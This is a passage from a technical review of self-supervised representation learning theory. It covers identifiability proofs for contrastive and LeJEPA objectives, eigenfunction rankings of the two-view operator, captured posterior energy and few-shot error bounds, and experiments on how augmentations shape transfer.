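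The training loss does not penalise this swirl. Both views of an input have the same content, so they land on the same point however the encoder bends the space. The swirl also preserves area, which keeps the outputs as evenly spread as before. Although the theorem does not predict it, the bending was mild in the simulations, and a linear regression recovered content with an $R^2$ of 0.98 even when style depended on content.

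If the shared factors differ slightly between the two views, the loss is no longer zero for every function of those factors, and its size depends on how the encoder distorts the space. Several theorems rely on this dependence to prove that the factors can be recovered up to a linear map.

### Recovery up to a rotation

*Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) analysed InfoNCE. It assumes that the hidden factors $u$ are uniformly distributed on a sphere. The partner's factors $\tilde{u}$ lie nearby and follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the Gaussian on a sphere. Its density is proportional to $\exp(\kappa\, u^\top \tilde{u})$, where a larger $\kappa$ means closer partners. The paper also assumes that the rendering function never maps two sets of factors to the same observation.

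With unlimited negatives, InfoNCE becomes a cross-entropy between this true distribution of partners and the one implied by the encoder. The encoder's distribution is proportional to $\exp(h(u)^\top h(\tilde{u})/\tau)$, where $h(u) = f(r(u))$ and $\tau$ is the temperature. A sufficiently flexible encoder minimises the cross-entropy by making the two distributions equal. It therefore preserves every dot product up to a constant factor, and only a rotation or reflection of the sphere does that. A linear probe on the representation can then do exactly as well as one on the true factors, because the same rotation or reflection can be applied to its weights.

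A second version of the theorem covers factors in a box or another convex region. There, a contrastive loss that uses the right distance recovers the factors up to an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift). If that distance is an L^p distance other than the Euclidean one, the loss leaves only the factors' order, signs and scale undetermined.

In simulations with ten factors, a linear regression from the representation to the factors had an $R^2$ of 99.4% when the assumptions held, compared with 99.7% for an encoder trained on the true factors. It stayed above 98% in eleven settings that broke an assumption. Recovery of individual factors was less robust, and the average correlation between recovered and true factors fell to 44–60% when the encoder's outputs had no bounds and either the true or the assumed distribution of partners was Gaussian. The $R^2$ of the linear regression also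 fell sharply once the factors as a whole were more tightly concentrated than the partners of a single input, because positive pairs then look just like negative pairs.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove a related result for LeJEPA. Balestriero and LeCun chose its isotropic Gaussian penalty because downstream tasks are unknown, and the theorem gives a separate reason for it. The hidden factors are independent of one another and have the same distribution in both views. Each factor in the second view is a function of its value in the first plus independent noise. In the Gaussian case,

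$$u' = \rho u + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta, \qquad u, \eta \sim N(0, I_N),$$

where $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. Among all encoders with isotropic Gaussian outputs, the average squared difference between views is at least $2(1-\rho)N$, and only a rotation or reflection of the true factors reaches that minimum.

The reason is that bending costs correlation. Any output coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1 splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares $w_1, w_2, w_3, \dots$ of the variance. The correlation between its values on the two views is

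$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \cdots \le \rho,$$

with equality only if the coordinate is linear. For $\rho = 0.9$, a linear coordinate adds 0.2 to the loss and a purely quadratic one adds 0.38, so a swirl would raise the loss. At $\rho = 1$, which is the case of strictly unchanged content, every power of $\rho$ equals 1 and the penalty on bending disappears.

Klindt and colleagues also bound the error that results from imperfect training. If the outputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, and the loss exceeds its minimum by $\delta$, their mean squared distance from a rotation of the true factors is at most $D + D^2$, where $D = \delta/(2\rho(1-\rho))$. An excess of 0.01 gives a bound of about 0.06 at $\rho = 0.9$ and 0.76 at $\rho = 0.99$. When the views are nearly identical, the loss must therefore be closer to its minimum to guarantee the same accuracy.

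Their converse theorem is more surprising. Within their class of worlds, if every minimiser with uncorrelated, unit-variance outputs is linear, the factors must be Gaussian. For any other distribution, the feature that agrees best across views stretches a factor unevenly, keeping the order of its values but not their spacing. The researchers verified all these proofs in the proof assistant Lean, taking some standard results as axioms.

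In simulations, a linear regression recovered up to 2,048 Gaussian factors with an $R^2$ above 0.999. The $R^2$ fell to 0.66 at 4,096 factors, but enlarging the batch from 256 to 1,024 examples restored it. A test on a simulated robot arm with two joints is closer to real data. With Gaussian joint angles, an encoder trained on images of the arm recovered the angles with an $R^2$ of 0.95 when $\rho$ was 0.9 or more. With angles taken from the arm's own purposeful movements, the $R^2$ for predicting the representation from the angles never exceeded 0.5. Predicting the angles from the representation, as a probe does, gave an $R^2$ of 0.80 for one joint and 0.78 for the other in the best setting. A linear probe would therefore lose accuracy, but less than the 0.5 suggests.

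### Does linear recovery need Gaussian factors?

The converse theorem depends on the training objective as well as on the world. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (Mikulasch and Zenke, 2026) describes many self-supervised losses as matching the distribution of the representations to an assumed model while keeping the representations' entropy high. On this account, SimCLR assumes that a representation's partner in a positive pair follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, and VICReg assumes a Gaussian one. Mikulasch and Zenke prove that the hidden factors are recovered up to an affine transformation if the factors at each time step, given the earlier ones, are Gaussian with a fixed covariance and a mean that can be any nonlinear function of the past. The proof also requires the encoder to be invertible on the data and the predictions to cover the whole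 space of factors.

The overall distribution of the factors may then take almost any shape. This does not contradict Klindt and colleagues, because their objective uses only squared differences and correlations between views, while Mikulasch and Zenke match the full distribution of the prediction errors. A curved map of the factors would make Gaussian errors non-Gaussian. In their test, the encoder received swirl-distorted images of a dot moving under noisy nonlinear dynamics. It recovered the dot's position up to an affine map with an $R^2$ of 0.94. Methods that prevent collapse by treating the target as a constant recovered the position only approximately.

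Requiring an invertible encoder is awkward because self-supervised learning is supposed to discard irrelevant detail. *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals Under Nuisance* (Mikulasch and Zenke, 2026) drops this requirement. It models each observation as a combination of a signal, which changes randomly but partly predictably from one observation to the next, and nuisance, which carries no information about the context once the signal is known. For Gaussian predictions, the signal is an affine function of the learned representation. The theorem requires contexts that vary enough to shift the signal in every direction, and training that reaches a perfect optimum, at which the representation keeps all the predictable information. Mikulasch and Zenke regard the second condition, which replaces the invertibility assumption, as the strongest. They formalised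 the main theorem in Lean.

They tested the theorem on 5 to 20 signal factors mixed with 15 nuisance factors. When training used the Stein estimator to raise the entropy, a linear regression recovered the signal with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99. With the kernel estimator, which corresponds to SimCLR, $R^2$ fell from 0.83 at 5 factors to 0.44 at 20. They then made pairs of Causal3DIdent images in which the object's position, rotation and colour were correlated at about 0.9 and everything else varied freely. With the Stein estimator, linear regression recovered each of these factors with an $R^2$ between 0.92 and 0.98. When the lighting and background were the signal instead, the regression still recovered one coordinate of the object's position, now a nuisance factor, with an $R^2$ of 0.64. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees that the representation contains the signal but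 doesn't guarantee that it excludes the nuisance.

### Separating blocks and single factors

A rotation can still mix content with style, so linear recovery alone does not identify which coordinates to keep. Hua and colleagues add a second kind of pair to LeJEPA, in which the content is identical and the style differs. If the representation is $Qu$ for a rotation $Q$, the content block of the output differs between two such views by $A\,\Delta S$, where $\Delta S$ is the change in style and $A$ is the part of $Q$ that maps style into that block. Requiring the content blocks to agree makes $A\,\Delta S = 0$ for every pair. If the style changes across all pairs span the style space, $A$ must be zero, and since $Q$ is a rotation, the style block then contains no content either. Each block is therefore recoverable up to a rotation of its own, and a linear probe can read content from the content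 block alone. The sizes of both blocks must be known in advance.

In a simulation with a shared encoder, the extra pairs raised the $R^2$ for the content block from 0.961 to 0.998. Hua and colleagues also trained a simulated robot to push a cube. When the camera moved, the robot succeeded in 71.5% of trials with the content block alone and 75.3% with both blocks, against 25.0% with ordinary LeJEPA. Since the robot did at least as well with both blocks, the gain cannot come simply from withholding style from the controller.

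Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, go further and recover single factors, up to order and sign. No test of the representations' distribution can do this for Gaussian factors, because a round Gaussian has the same distribution after any rotation. *DSReg* instead uses which observed variables each factor affects. Suppose position affects one set of pixels and colour another. The sum and the difference of position and colour would each affect both sets, so the original factors describe the data with the fewest dependencies. The theorem requires that no two factors affect exactly the same set of observed variables, and that their effects do not cancel. In tests on synthetic data and trained image encoders, the method recovered individual factors better than before without hurting prediction.

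For a linear probe with plenty of labels, this last step adds nothing, since the probe can absorb a rotation into its weights. It matters more to someone who wants to change one factor and leave the others alone. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) shows that models that predict the result of an action also recover single factors if the actions vary enough. Each factor is recovered only up to its own invertible function, which may be nonlinear. A linear probe can still apply a threshold to one factor after such a function, but it may not be able to compute a weighted sum of several factors, so it is reliable only for some tasks.

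### Assumptions that photographs strain

The assumption that rendering is invertible fails for an ordinary photograph whenever one object hides another, because scenes that differ only in the hidden part produce the same picture. The assumption that content stays unchanged fails when a crop removes the main object, such as a dog. Von Kügelgen and colleagues add that image augmentations tend to change several factors together, which may violate their condition on style, and that all their factors are continuous. This excludes object class, the most common downstream label, which is discrete.

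Another difficulty is choosing how many output coordinates the encoder should have. In simulations, an encoder with too few learned a mixture of the content, and one with too many used the spare coordinates for style, which raises the entropy. Mikulasch and Zenke point out, in their paper on distribution matching, that practical representations often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, whereas images are estimated to have a few tens. They conclude that self-supervised learning may discard little information and mostly rearrange it. That would make an invertible encoder more plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that training isolates content.

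Nobody knows the true factors behind a photograph, so tests on real images are indirect. Klindt and colleagues trained linear probes to predict nine annotated properties of ImageNet pictures. LeJEPA reached an average balanced accuracy of 67.7%, against 58.9% for DINO trained on the same images, 65.6% for DINOv2 trained on far more images, and 55.5% for raw pixels. The ranking is consistent with their theory, but LeJEPA could have kept these properties for some other reason.

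*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) separates two questions that such tests tend to conflate: whether repeated training gives the same representation up to a simple transformation, and whether that representation matches the factors behind the data. Researchers can check the first on photographs by training twice and comparing the representations, but a match doesn't settle the second, because both encoders could distort the factors in the same way.

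## Which tasks survive training on pairs of views

Luthra and colleagues, in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, start from the distribution of pairs of views, which anyone can sample, rather than trying to recover hidden factors. For each downstream task, they work out how much of it an idealized encoder keeps. The mathematics goes back to canonical correlation analysis. Karakasis and Saad recount that Hotelling introduced it in 1936 to find the combinations of two sets of variables that correlate most strongly. One of his examples used schoolchildren's reading and arithmetic scores.

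### Ranking features by stability

Let $X^{(1)}$ and $X^{(2)}$ be two views of the same input. The two-view operator $T$ turns any function $f$ of a view into another function:

$$(Tf)(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X^{(2)}) \mid X^{(1)} = x\right].$$

Given only the view $x$, $(Tf)(x)$ is the best guess of $f$ on another view of the same input. A function $\psi$ is an eigenfunction of $T$ if $T\psi = \lambda\psi$, where the eigenvalue $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\lambda = 1$, $\psi$ always has the same value on both views, and if $\lambda = 0$, seeing one view doesn't help predict the value of $\psi$ on the other.

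In the world of the four figures, suppose that each view shows the wrong shape with probability 0.05 and, independently, the wrong colour with probability 0.3. If the first view is a circle, the original is a circle with probability 0.95, so the second view is a circle with probability

$$0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905.$$

Since $s$ is $+1$ for a circle and $-1$ for a square, its expected value on the second view is $0.905 - 0.095 = 0.81$ when the first view is a circle and $-0.81$ when it is a square. Shape is therefore an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.81. For colour, the same calculation gives a probability of $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$ that the two views agree, and an eigenvalue of $0.58 - 0.42 = 0.16$. The match label is the product $sc$, and its eigenvalue is $0.81 \times 0.16 = 0.1296$ because the two kinds of error are independent.

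| Function of a view | Eigenvalue | Average squared difference between two views | Accuracy of guessing the original's label from one view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, $s$ | 0.81 | 0.38 | 95% |
| Colour, $c$ | 0.16 | 1.68 | 70% |
| Match, $sc$ | 0.1296 | 1.74 | 68% |

The constant function has eigenvalue 1 but gives no information about the figure. With four figures there are no other independent functions, so the list is complete. The third column follows from a formula in *Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions* (Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison, 2022), which gives the average squared difference between two views as $2 - 2\lambda$ for an eigenfunction with variance 1. A higher eigenvalue therefore means that the function changes less between views. Invariance here is a matter of degree, whereas earlier sections treated it as a property that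 a feature either has or lacks. If figures were repainted at random, as in the first section, colour would have eigenvalue 0, the extreme case.

In the Gaussian setting of Klindt and colleagues, the powers of $\rho$ that penalize nonlinear functions of a factor are eigenvalues of $T$. When factors differ in stability, a nonlinear function of a stable factor can therefore rank above a less stable factor. If one factor has correlation 0.9 and another 0.5, the quadratic function of the first has eigenvalue 0.81 and ranks above the second factor, which has eigenvalue 0.5.

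### What an idealized objective keeps

Luthra and colleagues analyse an encoder $F$ with $r$ output coordinates that solves

$$\max_F\ \mathbb{E}\left[\langle F(X^{(1)}), F(X^{(2)})\rangle\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[F(X)] = 0,\ \ \mathbb{E}[F(X)F(X)^\top] = I_r.$$

Training maximizes the agreement between the two views. The constraints, called whitening, require every coordinate of the encoder's output to have mean 0 and variance 1 and to be uncorrelated with the others. These constraints rule out collapse, because a constant encoder's output has variance 0.

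They prove that the coordinates of any solution span the same space as the $r$ eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues, leaving out the constant. Expanding each coordinate of $F$ in the eigenfunctions gives an agreement of $\sum_j \lambda_j w_j$, where $w_j$ is the total weight that the encoder gives to eigenfunction $j$. Whitening forces each $w_j$ to lie between 0 and 1 and the weights to add up to $r$, so the agreement is highest when the eigenfunctions with the $r$ largest eigenvalues get full weight and the rest get none. The solution is unique up to a rotation if $\lambda_r > \lambda_{r+1}$. In the world of the four figures, an encoder with one coordinate keeps shape, one with two keeps shape and colour, and one with three keeps shape, colour and match.

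Johnson and colleagues show that the top eigenfunctions minimise the worst-case error of linear predictors when all that is known about the downstream target is that its average squared difference between views is at most $\varepsilon$. For the four figures, an encoder that keeps only shape has a worst-case mean squared error of $\varepsilon/1.68$, because colour is the most stable function it lacks. An encoder that kept only colour would have a worst-case error of $\varepsilon/0.38$, more than four times as large.

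Several idealized versions of practical methods find the same space, though the practical methods do not solve exactly this problem. Johnson and colleagues show that the InfoNCE loss and two other contrastive losses have essentially the same minimum. At that minimum, the similarity of two views is the ratio between how often they occur as a positive pair and how often they would occur together by chance. In the world above, for instance, two red circles form a positive pair 2.1 times as often as they would by chance. Applying principal component analysis to this similarity yields the eigenfunctions of $T$. Luthra and colleagues analyze a loss like VICReg's, which penalizes departures from whitening instead of ruling them out. They find that it stretches coordinate $j$ to variance $1 + \lambda_j/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty, without changing the space. They also show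 that predicting one view's representation linearly from the other's leads to the same space. That version still imposes whitening and ignores the fixed targets that BYOL and its relatives use in training, so it does little to explain why those methods avoid collapse.

*Contextures* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea by replacing the second view with any "context" that accompanies the input, such as a class label, a masked sentence or a neighbour in a graph. It shows that many training methods approximate the top singular functions of the resulting operator. A larger network can come closer to those functions, but once it is close, further growth brings diminishing returns. Better features would then require a better context, one whose association with the input is neither too strong nor too weak. For the four figures, all the eigenvalues equal 1 with no flips, and all but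 the constant's equal 0 with flips half the time, so in both cases the eigenvalues give no ranking of the non-constant features.

### Captured posterior energy

A ranking of features is not enough to predict how well an encoder will do on a given task, and an encoder that resembles a supervised one need not favour any particular task. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Luthra, Yang and Galanti, 2025) compares a contrastive loss with a supervised variant that leaves inputs of the same class out of the negatives. With $C$ equally large classes, the two losses differ by at most $\log(1 + e^2/(C-1))$ for every encoder, which is about 0.007 for 1,000 classes. The difference is small because, with many classes, few negatives belong to the same class. But the bound is the same for every division of the data into classes of that size, including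 a random one, so it cannot explain why encoders separate dogs from cats better than they separate two random sets of photographs.

Luthra and colleagues (2026) supply a measure that depends on the task. Let the label $Y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, each half the time, and let the original input determine it. The posterior score

$$\eta(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$$

is the expected label given one view. It is near $+1$ or $-1$ when the view leaves little doubt, and 0 when the view is no help. The captured posterior energy $B$ is the squared length of the part of $\eta$ that lies in the space spanned by the encoder's coordinates, where the squared length of a function is its mean square. For the optimal encoder with $r$ coordinates,

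$$B = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \beta_j^2, \qquad \beta_j = \mathbb{E}[\eta(X)\,\psi_j(X)].$$

In the shape task, a view that shows a circle comes from a circle 95% of the time, so $\eta = 0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$ for circles and $-0.9$ for squares, or $\eta = 0.9s$. An encoder that keeps shape therefore has $B = 0.9^2 = 0.81$. With $r = 1$, colour and match both have $B = 0$, because their posterior scores are multiples of $c$ and $sc$, which are uncorrelated with $s$. For colour, $B$ rises to 0.16 at $r = 2$. For match, it stays at 0 until $r = 3$, when it reaches 0.1296. Each task's energy equals an eigenvalue here only because each label is an eigenfunction applied to the original figure.

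Most labels mix several eigenfunctions. Suppose the figures also differ in size, which is less stable across views than shape, and the label is "yes" if at least two of "circle", "red" and "large" are true. This label has a correlation of 0.5 with the true shape and 0.45 with the shape in a view. An encoder with $r = 1$ therefore captures $0.45^2 \approx 0.20$ of the label's energy, and a probe that answers "yes" for circles is right 72.5% of the time, so the task partly survives.

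For a centred and whitened encoder, the mean squared error of the best linear prediction of $Y$ from $F(X)$ is $1 - B$, so $B$ is the $R^2$ of a linear regression from the representation to the label. $B$ can be 0 for a task that another kind of probe would solve fairly well. For example, an encoder with $r = 2$ outputs the shape and colour of the view. A probe that multiplies the two predicts match correctly 68% of the time, which is the best possible accuracy from a single view, although $B = 0$. Even a linear classifier can do a little better than chance, reaching 59% by predicting the more likely label for three of the four kinds of view. Least-squares regression doesn't find this classifier because the best linear prediction is a constant.

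For any encoder, $B$ is also at most the squared length of $\eta$, which is 0.81 for shape because views sometimes show the wrong shape. Dividing $B$ by this maximum gives the share of the available signal that the encoder kept, which is 100% for shape at every $r$.

### Variance between the classes and within them

A class is easy to learn from a few examples if its members lie close together compared with their distance from the other class. Supervised networks often reach this state through neural collapse, in which all members of a class end up at nearly the same point. Self-supervised training has no labels and no reason to gather a class into a point. Luthra, Yang and Galanti therefore proposed to measure the spread only along the line that joins the two class averages, since spread in other directions does not carry an example towards the wrong class. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the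 class averages, $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ the covariance matrices within the classes, and $u$ the unit vector along $\mu_+ - \mu_-$. In the 2026 version, the directional class variance is

$$\tilde V = \frac{u^\top \Sigma_+ u + u^\top \Sigma_- u}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert^2}.$$

For a whitened encoder it depends on the captured energy alone:

$$\tilde V = \frac{1 - B}{2B}.$$

The class averages lie at distance $\sqrt{B}$ on either side of the origin, so the squared distance between them is $4B$. Whitening fixes the total variance along the line at 1. The separation of the averages accounts for $B$ of it, which leaves an average variance of $1 - B$ within each class, so the numerator is $2(1-B)$. For the shape task with $B = 0.81$, the law gives $0.19/1.62 \approx 0.117$. For colour with $r = 2$ it gives 2.6, and for match with $r = 2$ the class averages coincide, so the ratio is infinite.

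If the numerator includes the variance in all directions, the ratio becomes $(r - B)/(2B)$, which with 128 coordinates is at least 63.5 even when $B = 1$. So whitened representations cannot collapse in the supervised sense, and the usual measure will still show poor clustering for a task with perfect linear separation.

The same pattern appears in encoders without exact whitening. In *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026) trained encoders with four methods, including SimCLR and VICReg, on a subset of ImageNet. During training, directional variance fell from 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.13, while total variance fell only modestly and sometimes rose temporarily.

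### Learning from a few labels

The few-shot theorem concerns a very simple probe. It averages the representations of $m$ labelled examples from each class and assigns a new example to the class with the nearer average. For a centred and whitened encoder, Luthra and colleagues prove that its expected error is at most

$$1 - B \;+\; \frac{r - B}{m} \;+\; \frac{1 - B}{1 - B + 2mB}.$$

The term $1 - B$ accounts for the part of the label that a linear probe cannot predict, however many examples it has. The term $(r-B)/m$ comes from estimating the averages, which is harder in more dimensions. The last term bounds the chance that the estimated line between the averages points the wrong way.

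With $r = 1$, $m = 5$ and $B = 0.81$, the error bound for the shape task is $0.19 + 0.038 + 0.023 \approx 0.25$. The true error is almost exactly 0.05, because the probe fails when the new view shows the wrong shape, and the chance that five labelled views per class lead it to mix up the classes is below one in ten thousand. Adding colour to the representation raises the bound for shape to 0.45, and adding match as well raises it to 0.65, because the extra coordinates add noise to the averages and no energy to the task. An encoder that keeps more features can thus have a weaker guarantee for any one task when labels are scarce.

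Most of the gap between 0.25 and 0.05 comes from the term $1 - B$, which no proof that uses only $B$ could remove. Another encoder could have one coordinate that outputs about 1.11 for 81% of the circles and 0 for the rest, with the signs reversed for squares. It is centred and whitened and has the same $B = 0.81$. A tiny change to this encoder can push the examples at 0 to the wrong side, which makes the error 19%. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti prove more generally that, without further assumptions about the distribution, no bound that uses only the variance along the line can have a smaller leading constant than theirs.

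Earlier bounds were even looser. For the shape task with ten labels per class, the 2025 bound is about 0.99, which random guessing would satisfy, and the new bound is 0.22.

These bounds take the augmentation as given, but its strength also affects how many labels a probe needs. *Understanding Augmentation-based Self-Supervised Representation Learning via RKHS Approximation and Regression* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves error bounds for linear probes on encoders of any architecture. The bounds grow with the augmentation complexity, $\kappa$. In the example of the four figures, $\kappa^2$ is 2.1. It would be 4 if views never changed the figure and 1 if every view were random, so it roughly counts how many inputs can still be distinguished by their views. Stronger augmentation lowers $\kappa$ and the gap between training and test accuracy, but beyond some point it destroys information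 needed for the task. In language models trained to fill in masked words, test accuracy peaked with 15% of words masked on QNLI, a question-answering dataset, and with 40% masked on SST-2, a sentiment dataset. The researchers fine-tuned these models, so the peaks illustrate the trade-off but don't test the bounds for frozen encoders.

### Several tasks at once

One encoder has to serve many tasks, and the energies also describe how the tasks fit together. Let $u_i$ be the unit vector along the line between the class averages of task $i$. Luthra and colleagues bound the overlap between two such lines by

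$$|u_i^\top u_j| \le \frac{|\rho_{ij}| + \sqrt{\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j} + \sqrt{d_i d_j}}{\sqrt{B_i B_j}}.$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between the two labels, $\varepsilon_i$ is the uncertainty about label $i$ that remains after seeing one view, and $d_i$ is the energy of task $i$ that the encoder does not capture. Two unrelated tasks that the encoder captures almost completely must therefore lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so the output of a probe for one barely changes when the other changes.

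The theorem also shows that if tasks $1$ to $k$ have energies $B_1, \dots, B_k$, the average representation of each combination of labels lies close to a corner of a box with half-sides $\sqrt{B_1}, \dots, \sqrt{B_k}$. The sum of the terms $1 - B_t$ bounds the mean squared distance from the corners.

With $r = 2$, the average representation of the red circles is $(0.9, 0.4)$, and those of the other figures are $(0.9, -0.4)$, $(-0.9, 0.4)$ and $(-0.9, -0.4)$. These are the corners of a rectangle, and the lines for shape and colour are perpendicular. Match has no energy because both of its classes average to the centre of the rectangle. The theorem is of little use here, since it bounds the overlap between shape and colour by 1.11, and no overlap can exceed 1. The bound is this loose because one view is too weak a guide to the colour. If views changed colour as rarely as shape, the bound would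 be 0.23.

### Tests on photographs of faces

Luthra and colleagues tested the theory on CelebA, which has 202,599 photographs of faces labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They subsampled the images so that each attribute was true half the time. They trained one encoder on CelebA with VICReg and another with W-MSE, a method that whitens its outputs. They also used three encoders pretrained on ImageNet, one each with VICReg, Barlow Twins and I-JEPA, a joint-embedding predictive architecture. For each encoder, they used unlabelled pairs to estimate which directions of the representation were most stable across views, kept the top $r$, whitened them and measured $B$ for each attribute.

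The best captured of the 40 attributes came close to $B = 1$ at moderate $r$, but the average was well below that. Trained encoders had a higher $B$ than an untrained network over a broad range of $r$, so the captured energy did not come only from the architecture. When the researchers estimated $B$ on one half of the training images and measured directional variance on the other half, the variance followed $(1-B)/(2B)$ over more than two orders of magnitude. This law is an identity for whitened representations, so the close fit shows that the estimates are stable across the two halves but is not evidence about training.

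The researchers ran a more informative test of the claim that the task's energy lies in the stable directions. For each encoder, they discarded every direction whose eigenvalue was below a thousandth of the largest, without using labels. This left 763 of 2,048 directions for the ImageNet-trained VICReg, 806 of 2,048 for Barlow Twins and 263 of 1,280 for I-JEPA. The energies computed from these directions alone differed from those of the full representations by a median of less than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the encoders trained on CelebA, this agreement was expected because the stable directions span almost the whole representation space.

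This result supports the theory only in part, because the researchers estimated the stable directions within each encoder's own representation. If an encoder had lost an attribute completely, both numbers would be near zero and so would agree. The test therefore does not establish that the encoders found the true top eigenfunctions of the two-view operator on photographs.

The few-shot bound was above the measured error in every configuration. The error bounds for the attribute that separates male from female faces, with the W-MSE encoder, were as follows.

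| Labelled examples per class | Bound from captured energy | Bound of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 138.1 |
| 5 | 0.253 | 32.1 |
| 10 | 0.223 | 20.6 |
| 100 | 0.190 | 6.70 |
| 500 | 0.161 | 3.53 |

An error bound above 0.5 is useless for a balanced yes-or-no task, and the 2025 bound exceeded 0.5 for all 40 attributes. The comparison somewhat favours the newer bound, since the researchers chose its best $r$ for each number of labels but evaluated the older bound on the full representation. Calculating $B$ also takes far more labels than the five or ten in question. The bound explains why few labels suffice for some attributes, but someone with only ten labels could not use it to find out whether they will be enough.

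For several tasks, the researchers examined 1,646 sets of three attributes per encoder. In sets with higher average $B$, the averages were closer to the corners of the predicted box and the lines were closer to perpendicular.

### Assumptions behind the ranking

The result about the top $r$ eigenfunctions describes a perfect optimum with unlimited data. With a finite dataset, a flexible encoder can make two views agree on almost anything. For example, it could memorize an arbitrary number for each training image and output it for both views. Karakasis and Saad warn that a high correlation between transformed views may come from the transformations rather than from anything real the views share, especially when there are many transformations to choose from.

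The ranking can fail even with unlimited data. If views of different photographs never coincide, every function of the original photograph is perfectly stable, and every labelling, sensible or not, has eigenvalue 1. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that standard augmentations come close to this. In their experiments on handwritten digits, they could recover fewer eigenfunctions when augmentation was weaker. Overlap between views of different photographs therefore matters as much as stability. It is often drawn as an augmentation graph, which links views of the same input.

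The theory also requires the two views to be independent given the original input. This holds when training draws the two augmentations separately, but not when the choice of one view depends on the other, as when a method picks two parts of an image that must not overlap. The eigenvalues of $T$ can then be negative. For I-JEPA, which learns by predicting hidden parts of an image, Luthra and colleagues had to substitute ordinary augmented pairs, so their analysis of that encoder does not use the pairs it was trained on.

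The exact formulas apply to balanced yes-or-no labels and whitened representations. Whitening is easy to apply after training and does not affect a linear probe with plenty of labels, but the few-shot bound does not hold without it. The bound also assumes that labelled examples and test examples come from the same distribution as the training views. The shape probe would make almost no mistakes on clean figures, so the mismatch helps here, but a mismatch can also do harm. Johnson and colleagues leave open how close to optimal the top eigenfunctions would remain if the inputs or the augmentations changed.

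## When invariance removes what a task needs

If a label depends on something that the augmentations change, an encoder trained with them captures little of that task's posterior energy. One encoder could still serve every task if the same changes left the labels of all useful tasks unaffected. Ericsson and Gouk (2021) tested this in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* by training encoders that differed only in their augmentations.

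### Spatial and appearance encoders

They trained three ResNet-50 encoders on ImageNet with MoCo-v2, a contrastive method. The Spatial encoder used crops and horizontal flips, the Appearance encoder used colour changes, greyscale and blur, and the Default encoder used all of these.

Ericsson and Gouk measured invariance by altering 1,000 validation photographs and computing the cosine similarity between the representations before and after each alteration. A similarity of 1 means perfect invariance. For rotation, the similarity was 0.70 for the Spatial encoder, 0.45 for the Default and 0.09 for the Appearance encoder. For a change of hue, the order reversed, with 0.42 for the Spatial encoder, 0.93 for the Default and 0.99 for the Appearance encoder. None of the three was trained with rotations, so invariance to crops and flips had carried over to rotation, a related change.

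The pattern also carried over, in part, to real photographs. For pictures of one object from different angles, the similarity was 0.88 for Spatial, 0.77 for Default and 0.64 for Appearance. For pictures of one scene at different exposures, it was 0.69, 0.90 and 0.96, in the same order. Five of eight such comparisons were statistically significant. The results for lighting were less clear-cut. When a spotlight moved around an object in a dark room, the Spatial encoder was the most invariant (0.90, against 0.79 for Appearance), although it was trained without colour augmentation. Moving the light hides different parts of the object, which is arguably closer to cropping than to recolouring.

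Each encoder retained information about properties it had not learned to be invariant to. On the rendered images of Causal3DIdent, a nonlinear regression predicted the spotlight's colour with an $R^2$ of 0.91 from the Spatial encoder and 0.22 from the Appearance encoder. For the object's rotation about one axis, the $R^2$ was 0.67 from the Spatial encoder and 0.84 from the Appearance encoder.

Ericsson and Gouk then fitted linear probes for six tasks. Three are recognition tasks, scored by accuracy. The other three, scored by $R^2$, involve locating facial landmarks (300W and CelebA) and body joints (Leeds Sports Pose).

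| Encoder | CIFAR-10 | Caltech101 | Flowers | 300W | CelebA | Sports Pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55% | 25% | 21% | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Default | 96% | 87% | 83% | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Spatial | 92% | 65% | 74% | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Appearance | 84% | 57% | 20% | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Spatial + Appearance | 95% | 74% | 68% | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Three Default encoders | 96% | 87% | 83% | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
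| Default + Spatial + Appearance | 95% | 86% | 81% | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.33 |

The clearest conflict is between Flowers and 300W. The Appearance encoder was no better than an untrained network at telling flower species apart on Flowers, but it was the best at finding facial landmarks on 300W. The Spatial encoder did worse than an untrained network on 300W, and the standard augmentations lowered $R^2$ there by 0.21. The other tasks show less conflict. The Default encoder almost matched the Appearance encoder on CelebA and beat both the Appearance and Spatial encoders on Sports Pose.

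The Default encoder also beat the Spatial one by 22 points on Caltech101, an object recognition task where colour should matter little. A likely reason is that the Spatial encoder, whose training never altered colours, learned the colour-matching shortcut that Chen and colleagues found in SimCLR.

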